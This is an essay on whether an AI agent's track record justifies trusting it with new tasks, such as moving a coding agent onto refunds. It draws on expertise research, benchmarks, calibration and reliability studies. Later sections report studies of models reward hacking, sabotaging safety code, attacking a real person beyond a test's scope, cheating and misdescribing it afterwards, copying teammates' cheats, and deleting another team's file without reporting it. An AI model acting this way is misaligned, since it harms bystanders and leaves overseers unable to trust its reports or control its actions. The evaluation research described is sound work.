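Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying experts with remarkably good intuition. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

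Fire commanders can learn from experience to judge whether a building will collapse, because burning buildings usually give some warning and the commanders soon find out what happened. A trader who has a feeling about a stock lacks similarly reliable signs, because if public information reliably predicted the price, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

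For the coding agent, fixing bugs meets both conditions fairly well. The same faults tend to produce the same symptoms, and the tests and the engineer soon reveal a bad fix. Refunds are partly regular, since the purchase date and the price settle many requests. But a message may contain no sign of whether a customer's story about a hospital stay is true, and then practice wouldn't help. The feedback is also uneven, because a dishonest customer who gets paid won't complain and an honest one who is refused may just leave. If the agent saved a note that its refusals must be right because nobody had objected, it would repeat the physician's error.

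Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, who learn on the job. A language model acquires most of its skill in training, so the agent's owner also has to ask whether that training included good feedback on tasks like the new one. The vendor may be able to tell the owner, who can't learn this from the agent's track record.

Within one profession, people may meet the conditions for expertise in some tasks but not others. Auditors who are skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices can be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. They warn that professionals and the people watching them struggle to tell where the skill ends, and that confidence is a poor guide. But the engineers and weather forecasters Klein describes tended to refuse questions outside their competence,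 perhaps because they had learned their limits as well as their skills from clear feedback.

Medical expertise can be narrow. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and his colleagues found that a doctor's performance on one simulated case poorly predicted their performance on the next, a pattern that medical educators call case specificity. Later studies typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between performance on different cases.

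Low correlations between single cases are compatible with a useful record. If scores on any two cases correlate at r, two averages of k cases each should correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If doctors' scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2, their average scores on two sets of ten cases correlate at 0.71. A doctor's average over ten cases is therefore a good guide to their average over ten more of the same mix. It is a much weaker guide to their score on any one case, with a correlation of 0.38, and even an unlimited number of past cases would raise that only to 0.45.

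In 2006, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reanalysed Canadian exam results and found more variation between questions about the same case than between cases. Some of what looked like separate skills for separate diseases may therefore have come from asking too few questions about each case. Similarly, an owner who sees an agent fail at one refund can't tell whether it lacks the skill or got an unlucky case.

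### Choosing an expert by their record

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can compare their arguments, credentials, possible biases and support from other experts, but Goldman put particular hope in track records. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good reason to trust the astronomer about the next eclipse.

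An astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is also some reason to trust them about the return of a comet, but much less reason to trust them about life on Mars. To see why, a novice has to know some astronomy, namely that eclipses and comets depend on the same laws of motion. So a novice can check the record without expertise, but needs some to judge which other claims it supports.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who apply criteria like Goldman's come close to trespassing themselves. For example, they may learn that both experts have a financial interest but can't reliably judge which interest is more compromising. Satta, however, thinks judges and jurors can often spot serious trespassing from an expert's credentials and record. The jury in the Weeks case heard the witnesses' credentials and convicted anyway, so this information is not always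 enough.

The pessimistic view seems right about biases and arguments but too strong for outcomes that anyone can check. An owner who understands nothing about language models can still have someone compare 200 of the agent's refund decisions with the company's policy. The owner needs to understand more only to judge whether a good record on bug fixes predicts good refund decisions.

### Whether AI models know their limits

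The owner would have less need to take that step if the agent could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to estimate whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the models' estimates were less well calibrated on them.

In 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked newer models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. During longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked. Some became less overconfident after seeing examples of their own failures.

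Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when they should. Their AbstentionBench, also from 2025, includes questions that rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models about 24 percent worse at declining, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training usually targets. A carefully written instruction helped, so it is worth telling a refund agent exactly when to stop and ask. Models have improved a great deal since these studies, but improvement in their answers doesn't guarantee that they have become better at recognizing when to decline.

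Overconfidence matters most when an agent's confidence determines which decisions a person reviews. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests. It decides 900 of them without review, reporting 95 percent confidence in each, and passes the other 100 to a person. If the agent is well calibrated, about 45 of the 900 decisions will be wrong. If it is right only 85 percent of the time at that confidence level, about 135 will be wrong.

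An owner who checks a sample of the 900 will notice the problem and can require more confidence before the agent acts alone. This works only if the agent discriminates, meaning that it is usually more confident about its good decisions than its bad ones. The sample also has to come from refunds, because an agent that is well calibrated about bugs may not be well calibrated about customers. The owner can also add some requests that the policy doesn't cover and count how many the agent passes to a person.

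## How far an AI model's competence carries from one task to another

The third premise of the argument for extending trust is that the new task draws on the ability the agent showed in its record. Much of the coding agent's ability comes from its underlying language model, and researchers have given hundreds of such models the same tests. The results leave little doubt that models good at one kind of work tend to be good at others, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a particular agent will fail at refunds.

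### Good models tend to be good at everything

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on the rest, even when one is about law and another about physics. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for a few underlying quantities that could account for the differences between models' scores, and found that a single quantity accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. That quantity may not be a single general skill. Training a bigger model on more data tends to improve its scores in both law and physics, so the two would rise together even if they had nothing else in common.

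Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a similar analysis in 2025 and also found one dominant factor, plus a smaller one. Burnham named the smaller factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Models with high Claudiness did well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A software company choosing between the two for a coding agent by their overall scores would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

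Competence also tends to carry over when the test itself changes. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by John Miller and colleagues, found the same pattern under larger changes, such as wildlife cameras in new locations. When the researchers plotted, on a suitable scale, each model's accuracy before a change against its accuracy afterwards, the points lay close to a straight line.

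There were exceptions, and the relation was much weaker when models that look for tumours in tissue samples were given samples from a different hospital. In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues reported real datasets on which the models that did better before the shift did worse after it. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases partly because of how researchers chose the models. Most of this work is about classifying images, and switching hospitals is a smaller change than switching from bug reports to refund requests.

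### From a ranking to a failure rate

Even if models' scores on two tests correlate perfectly, the correlation alone doesn't determine how well a model will score on the second test. For example, three models' success rates at fixing bugs could correlate perfectly with their success rates at handling refunds, whether refunds are easy or hard for language models.

| Model | Bug fixes | Refunds, if they are easy | Refunds, if they are hard |
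|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 94% | 60% |
| B | 94% | 96% | 68% |
| C | 98% | 98% | 76% |

In both worlds, the correlation between performance on bug fixes and performance on refunds is 1, and model C is the best choice for refunds. But C fails on 2 percent of refunds in one world and 24 percent in the other, even though its bug-fixing record is the same in both. Recht's result was similar, in that the ranking stayed intact but every score was lower.

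To get a rate from the ranking, the owner would need to know where the line lies, which takes results from several models on both jobs. Nobody has run several models on this company's refund requests. The owner could, but it would be simpler to run only the company's own agent on them, which would give the rate without the line.

Real correlations are also below 1. If refund success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, and the correlation with bug fixes is 0.9, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

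10 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4 points

A forecast of 91 percent success would therefore have a margin of nearly 9 points either way, so the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to 18 percent. An owner might grant the permission if the rate were close to zero but refuse it at 18 percent.

Correlations measured across all models also exaggerate how well one test distinguishes among the best ones. The 0.9 correlation comes from models that range from poor to excellent. Among the leading models, scores on the first test might vary only a third as much, while the error in predicting the second test's scores stays the same. The correlation among those models would then be about 0.57. Milletarì and Kundu describe Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks on which no model was the best in every scenario, not even those with the best overall averages.

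### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

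In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors of those two models. They roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the staff tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65 percent. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard either.

A few unusual tasks could explain part of a gap like this. If the November round was about as large as October's, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

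The October models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the length limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent can evidently run an experiment competently and still misread the result. A refund agent could make a similar mistake if it lost its connection to the order database and concluded that the customer had never bought anything.

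Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch trusts the model with charts because it tested the model on them, and it partly automates that step in its daily work. But when Hong and colleagues gave the same model many examples of the house style and asked it to design a graphic, it produced a cluttered one.

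Other results show large differences between kinds of work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of the projects. The best agent had managed only 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out, so the gap is closing fast. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where its predecessor had also trailed on Epoch's index. The two results come from different testers and tasks, so a model's weak spots may be as lasting as its general ability, and an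 owner can learn something from them.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares two kinds of work in which AI models improved at about the same rate but differed widely in competence. In early 2026, the longest tasks that METR estimated models could complete half the time were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking than for METR's main set of mostly software tasks. A five-hour limit on programming would correspond to a limit of three to eight minutes on clicking. Both limits were doubling roughly twice a year. When Epoch's researcher asked an agent to copy an article from one website to another, it copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

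The remaining gaps in AI models' competence may be getting harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but still finds it well behind people at important parts of many tasks, and says these weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This makes an agent's work harder to check, because an owner can look for a known fault such as made-up footnotes more easily than for a weakness nobody can describe.

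### Doing research and judging it

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, provides a comparison between two tasks that look closely related. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

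A person who can do research that well can normally recognise a good research proposal. But in *TASTE*, published the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, and the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

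The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so each of these scores has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The best model in August may have been little better than chance, and the one that scored below chance may have done so by bad luck. The labels are also experts' opinions about which proposal is better, not results from carrying both out. Still, the newer models are more capable in general but don't seem to judge proposals any better.

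Feedback is the most likely reason for the difference. An agent trying to reduce flattery can measure it after each attempt and keep what works. It gets no such score when choosing between two proposals, just as the coding agent would have no tests to run when handling refund requests.

### Accuracy and reliability

An average success rate can also leave out how steadily an agent performs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and devised 12 measures for them. It tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One consists of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. The other simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds. The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions, then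 faced reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed one time in five.

| Dimension | What it covers | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeating a task gives the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats, but many stumbled over rewording |
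| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration improved, but the ability to tell successes from failures improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | Recent models broke rules much less often |

Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. The score rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks, possibly because customer service is more structured. The overall score leaves out safety because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

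To measure the consistency of results, Rabanser and colleagues estimate an agent's success rate p on each task and average the following over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A steady agent might get the same nine tickets in ten right every time and always get the tenth wrong, while an erratic agent has a 90 percent chance of getting each ticket right. Both are 90 percent accurate, but the steady agent's consistency is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.64. The owner can find out which tickets the steady agent gets wrong and keep them away from it. This wouldn't work with the erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on any ticket.

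The two agents would leave similar records if each did every ticket once, as usually happens in real work. The coding agent fixed each of its 300 bugs once, so to see how consistent it is, the owner would have to give it some of the old bugs several more times.

The consistency score can fall when a model improves, which may explain part of the lag. A model that never solves a hard task scores 1 for consistency on it. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score drops to 0, although few owners would mind the change. For the refund decision, the success rate matters more than this score. The trouble with rewording seems more serious, because customers can ask for the same thing in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They also found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in all models on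 the customer service benchmark.

Their study has limits. After discarding tasks with faulty answer keys and similar errors, they had only 26 airline tasks left, and they used only one agent set-up on each benchmark. Several of the models now have successors, and a later benchmark tested some of these successors on much easier work.

### Four versions of an easy task

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, whose versions differ in names, clause order or details of the picture but test the same skill at the same difficulty. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get 16 correct answers out of 16 if it tried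 each version in a family four times.

The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but managed all 16 on an average of 86 percent of families. The drop was much larger for some models than for others:

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries, if every try were independent | All 16 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |

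The middle column is the single-try rate raised to the 16th power. Both models did far better than that because they tended to miss the same questions repeatedly. But repeated failure on one question was a poor predictor of failure on the other three in its family. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5 percent of questions right four times out of four. If its results on the four versions of a question were independent, it would have passed about 90 percent of families, and it passed 92.4 percent. In the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four versions.

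The models that made these errors seem to have the skill but to fail because of details in one version that a person wouldn't notice. If they lacked the skill, they would tend to fail all four versions. Different models often failed the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and hardly any had trouble with the other three.

For an owner, this means that success on three near-copies of a task is only slightly better evidence about the fourth than success on other easy tasks would be. The fourth will probably go well too, but mainly because the model gets nearly everything right, not because of anything specific to that kind of task.

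The benchmark makes models look worse than they would on ordinary easy work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong. The models also had no tools, while an agent could write a short program to count or sort. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. The nine best models passed 83 to 97 percent of the text-only families but 64 to 89 percent of those with pictures. A refund agent that has only read typed messages could therefore become noticeably less reliable when customers start attaching photos of receipts.

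In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A refund agent might similarly ignore a change if its company extended the refund period from the usual 30 days to 45. It might keep refusing refunds on day 40 because it had learned the 30-day rule from many other shops.

A model's performance also depends on the setting that controls how long it reasons before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5 percent of the mathematical and rule-following families at high effort and 55.1 percent at low effort, while its results on vision barely changed. An owner who lowers the setting to save money can't assume that the old record still applies, and performance may drop more on some tasks than on others.

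### Predicting success from what a task demands

If neither an overall score nor success on similar tasks is enough to predict how an agent will do on a new task, the owner could try breaking the task down into the abilities it requires. Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Some rate how much a task requires of a general ability, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds. Others rate how much knowledge of a field it requires, or features such as how unusual it is.

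The method has three steps. First, a language model uses written rubrics to rate every question in a large set on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for extreme demand. Next, the researchers test an AI model on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Finally, they train a statistical model on the ratings and results to predict how the AI model will do on questions it hasn't seen.

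Suppose the coding agent has an ability of 4.5 in logical reasoning and 3 in modelling other people's minds, and that its chance of success depends on the gap between ability and demand as follows:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (ability − demand)))

A routine refund might demand level 2 in reasoning and level 1 in modelling minds. The formula gives success rates of 98 percent for reasoning and 95 percent for modelling minds, so the agent should do well. If the customer may be lying about a hospital stay, the task could demand level 4 in modelling minds, and the success rate for that demand would fall to 18 percent.

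The owner could not have learned from the 300 bug fixes that the agent's ability to model other people's minds was 3. Fixing a bug requires almost none of this ability, so an agent with an ability of 1 and an agent with an ability of 5 would have done equally well. Testing the agent on twenty old requests that depend on whether a customer is being honest would be more informative than 300 more bug fixes.

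Zhou and colleagues studied 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. According to Microsoft, where some of them work, the system predicted success or failure with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80 percent of questions right will be correct 80 percent of the time. More usefully, the ratings predicted success better than methods that work directly from the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

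The questions had short answers that a program could mark, so the results don't show how well the method would work for an agent that takes many steps. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests another limit, because its four versions of a question would get nearly the same ratings. The method would therefore make the same prediction for all four, even when a model always fails one and always passes the rest. Ratings like these should predict the success rate across many refunds better than they predict which refund will go wrong.

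### How people generalise about AI

Most owners form an impression of an agent without rating anything. Judging people this way works fairly well, because we know which tasks people tend to find harder than others. Someone who can solve a difficult equation, for example, can usually count the mugs in a picture.

Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 types of question and found a rank correlation of −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest types. The research team had written the questions to make models fail, which could exaggerate the contrast. But even within the final set, questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for models than questions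 that only three solved.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what people infer from an AI model's answers. They showed participants how a person or a model had answered one question, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected nearly 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. The judgments followed regular patterns, so the researchers could predict them and compare them with how language models actually performed.

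Participants were much better at predicting how people would perform than how models would. As a result, when mistakes were serious and people would use a model only where they felt sure of it, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than simpler ones on the questions people chose to give them. People keep a weak model away from important work because its mistakes are visible, but after seeing a strong model answer a few hard questions, they rely on it for others, including some that it will get wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same problem can arise at any level of ability when errors occur where people don't expect them. An owner who has seen the coding agent repair an obscure fault in the payment system will find it hard to believe that it could misread the date on a receipt.

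People can also generalise too far from failures. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on mistakes in public services, such as allocating benefits. Learning that one algorithm had failed lowered participants' expectations of a different algorithm more than learning that one official had failed lowered their expectations of another official. The researchers traced this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

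Language models may be more alike than people are, since 15 of 18 models from competing companies failed the same version of an easy question. Many agents from different companies also run on the same underlying model. If another shop's refund agent makes an embarrassing mistake, a shop owner has good reason to take notice and can test their own agent with the same request.

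## Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

The fourth premise of the argument for extending trust is that an agent's conduct stays the same when stakes and opportunities change. The engineer read every change the coding agent made in its 300 tasks. If the agent never deleted a test to make a bug look fixed, it may be unwilling to do so, or those tasks may never have made it worth trying. The premise is false of an agent that behaves well only to earn trust, or only when it recognises a test. An agent with no such plan may also act differently when its surroundings change.

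### One record, many explanations

Suppose the company tries the agent on refunds for a month, with a reviewer checking its decisions, and the agent never pays a claim that the policy excludes. It may be following the policy, or it may be doing whatever the reviewer will approve. Both would lead to the same decisions under review, so the owner can't tell which it is doing from reviewed refunds, however many there are.

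Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in new situations from its past behaviour. They consider an idealised agent that uses an internal model of the world to predict the result of each possible action, then takes the action with the best predicted result. They assume that the agent's predictions are correct in the setting where it has been observed, and that the observer knows its goal. Both assumptions make the agent easier to predict.

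In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. The patients belong to five hidden groups of equal size:

| Group | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Normal | No | Yes |
| 3 | Normal | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Normal | No | No |

B works for 60 percent of patients and A for 40 percent, so the system prescribes B. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the high level. The system's choice will depend on what its internal model predicts for groups 2, 3 and 5, since nobody has seen those patients with high blood pressure.

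Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the whole table. In one, when everyone has high blood pressure, A works for 20 percent of patients and B for 80 percent. In the other, A works for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. Systems with these models would make identical choices until the second drug arrives. Then a system with the first model would keep prescribing B, and a system with the second model would switch to A.

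The preference gap measures how strongly the system favours one action over another:

preference gap = expected result of B − expected result of A

Both expectations come from the system's own model of the new setting. Results run from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1, and the system chooses B if it is positive. Groups 1 and 4 had high blood pressure anyway, so their results are known. B works for both groups and A only for group 4, which puts B ahead by 0.2 across all patients. The other three groups make up 60 percent of patients and could move the gap by up to 0.6 either way:

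lowest gap = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

highest gap = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The range includes both signs, so observers can't rule out either treatment.

The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action after a known change like this one. That condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the record. If 90 percent of patients had had high blood pressure from the start, with B working for all of them and A for half, the gap would be between 0.35 and 0.55, and observers could be sure the agent would choose B. The second theorem shows that watching the agent in several settings can narrow the range further.

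The third theorem covers an unspecified shift, in which everyone knows that something has changed but not how. Whatever the record contains, the preference gap can then be anywhere from −1 to 1, and observers can't rule out any action. An owner who can say only that refunds are "different" from bug fixes is in much the same position.

According to the fourth theorem, observers regain some ability to predict the system's behavior if they know how the situation has changed. Suppose the system moves to a hospital with older patients, 90 percent of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40 percent before. Observers who know this can calculate that the gap for a patient with high blood pressure is at least −0.55. This rules out the strongest preferences for A, but the system might still choose A.

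The range also widens if the agent's goal differs slightly from what the observers think it is. Suppose the agent pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 percent of the time when a patient is healthy. In the example with the second drug, the range is then −0.64 to 0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the range is again −1 to 1.

These theorems establish what observers can't rule out, but two explanations that fit a record equally well may not be equally plausible, and a developer who knows how the training worked may have good reason to prefer one. An owner can also test the agent by having it handle a batch of old refund requests without a reviewer. This would help to distinguish an agent that follows the policy from one that follows the reviewer, whereas another month of reviewed refunds would not.

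### Good answers and bad actions

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model whose conduct depended on the setting in this way. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to reward hack, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded, and its conduct also became worse in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

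They then gave it ordinary safety training, which rewarded good behavior in chat-like conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. The researchers had set up the cheating on purpose, so the 12 percent figure is not an estimate for commercial agents. But the study shows that safety training can improve an agent's conduct in the settings it covers while conduct elsewhere stays poor. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

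The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a related split in models that companies had trained in their usual way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack someone unconnected to the test, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

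*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful action and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no damage, or asked it about the situation.

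After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the action was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still took the action in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it took the action in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often took the action in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

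In the runs where the models went ahead, they explicitly considered harm to real people in their written reasoning only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often argued that its target was simulated, on grounds that didn't support this. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured that conclusion, which made the action seem acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to check.

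These figures come from variations on a single incident, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so they provide little evidence about how often an office agent would do harm. They better support the claim that a model's answers can be poor predictors of its actions.

Asking a model about its conduct afterwards may be no more reliable. In separate cybersecurity tests, AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. If the software company's owner asks the agent whether it would ever pay a refund it believed to be fraudulent,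 the answer mostly shows how the agent responds to such questions, rather than whether it would pay the refund.

### What a colleague's cheating does

The coding agent has worked alone, but in the refund queue it might see how other agents handled earlier requests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models to test how such examples affect conduct. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

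In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated to pass a faulty test. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra.

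Even a small change in the instructions could affect whether agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents with an empty team record who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, and there is some evidence for both. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or it may show them a method that works. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval evidently mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

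The habit carried over to a second problem if the agent stayed in the same conversation. On the second problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The change seems to depend largely on what is in the conversation, so an owner may be able to undo most of it by starting a new one.

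All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Real tasks can usually be done honestly, so cheating rates would probably be lower. But owners sometimes set targets that an agent can't meet honestly, such as closing every refund request within an hour when some need a document from the customer. If the agent can see that a colleague met the target by refunding everyone, its clean record from working alone is little reason to expect that it won't do the same.

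Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

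### What an average rate leaves out

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results from the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

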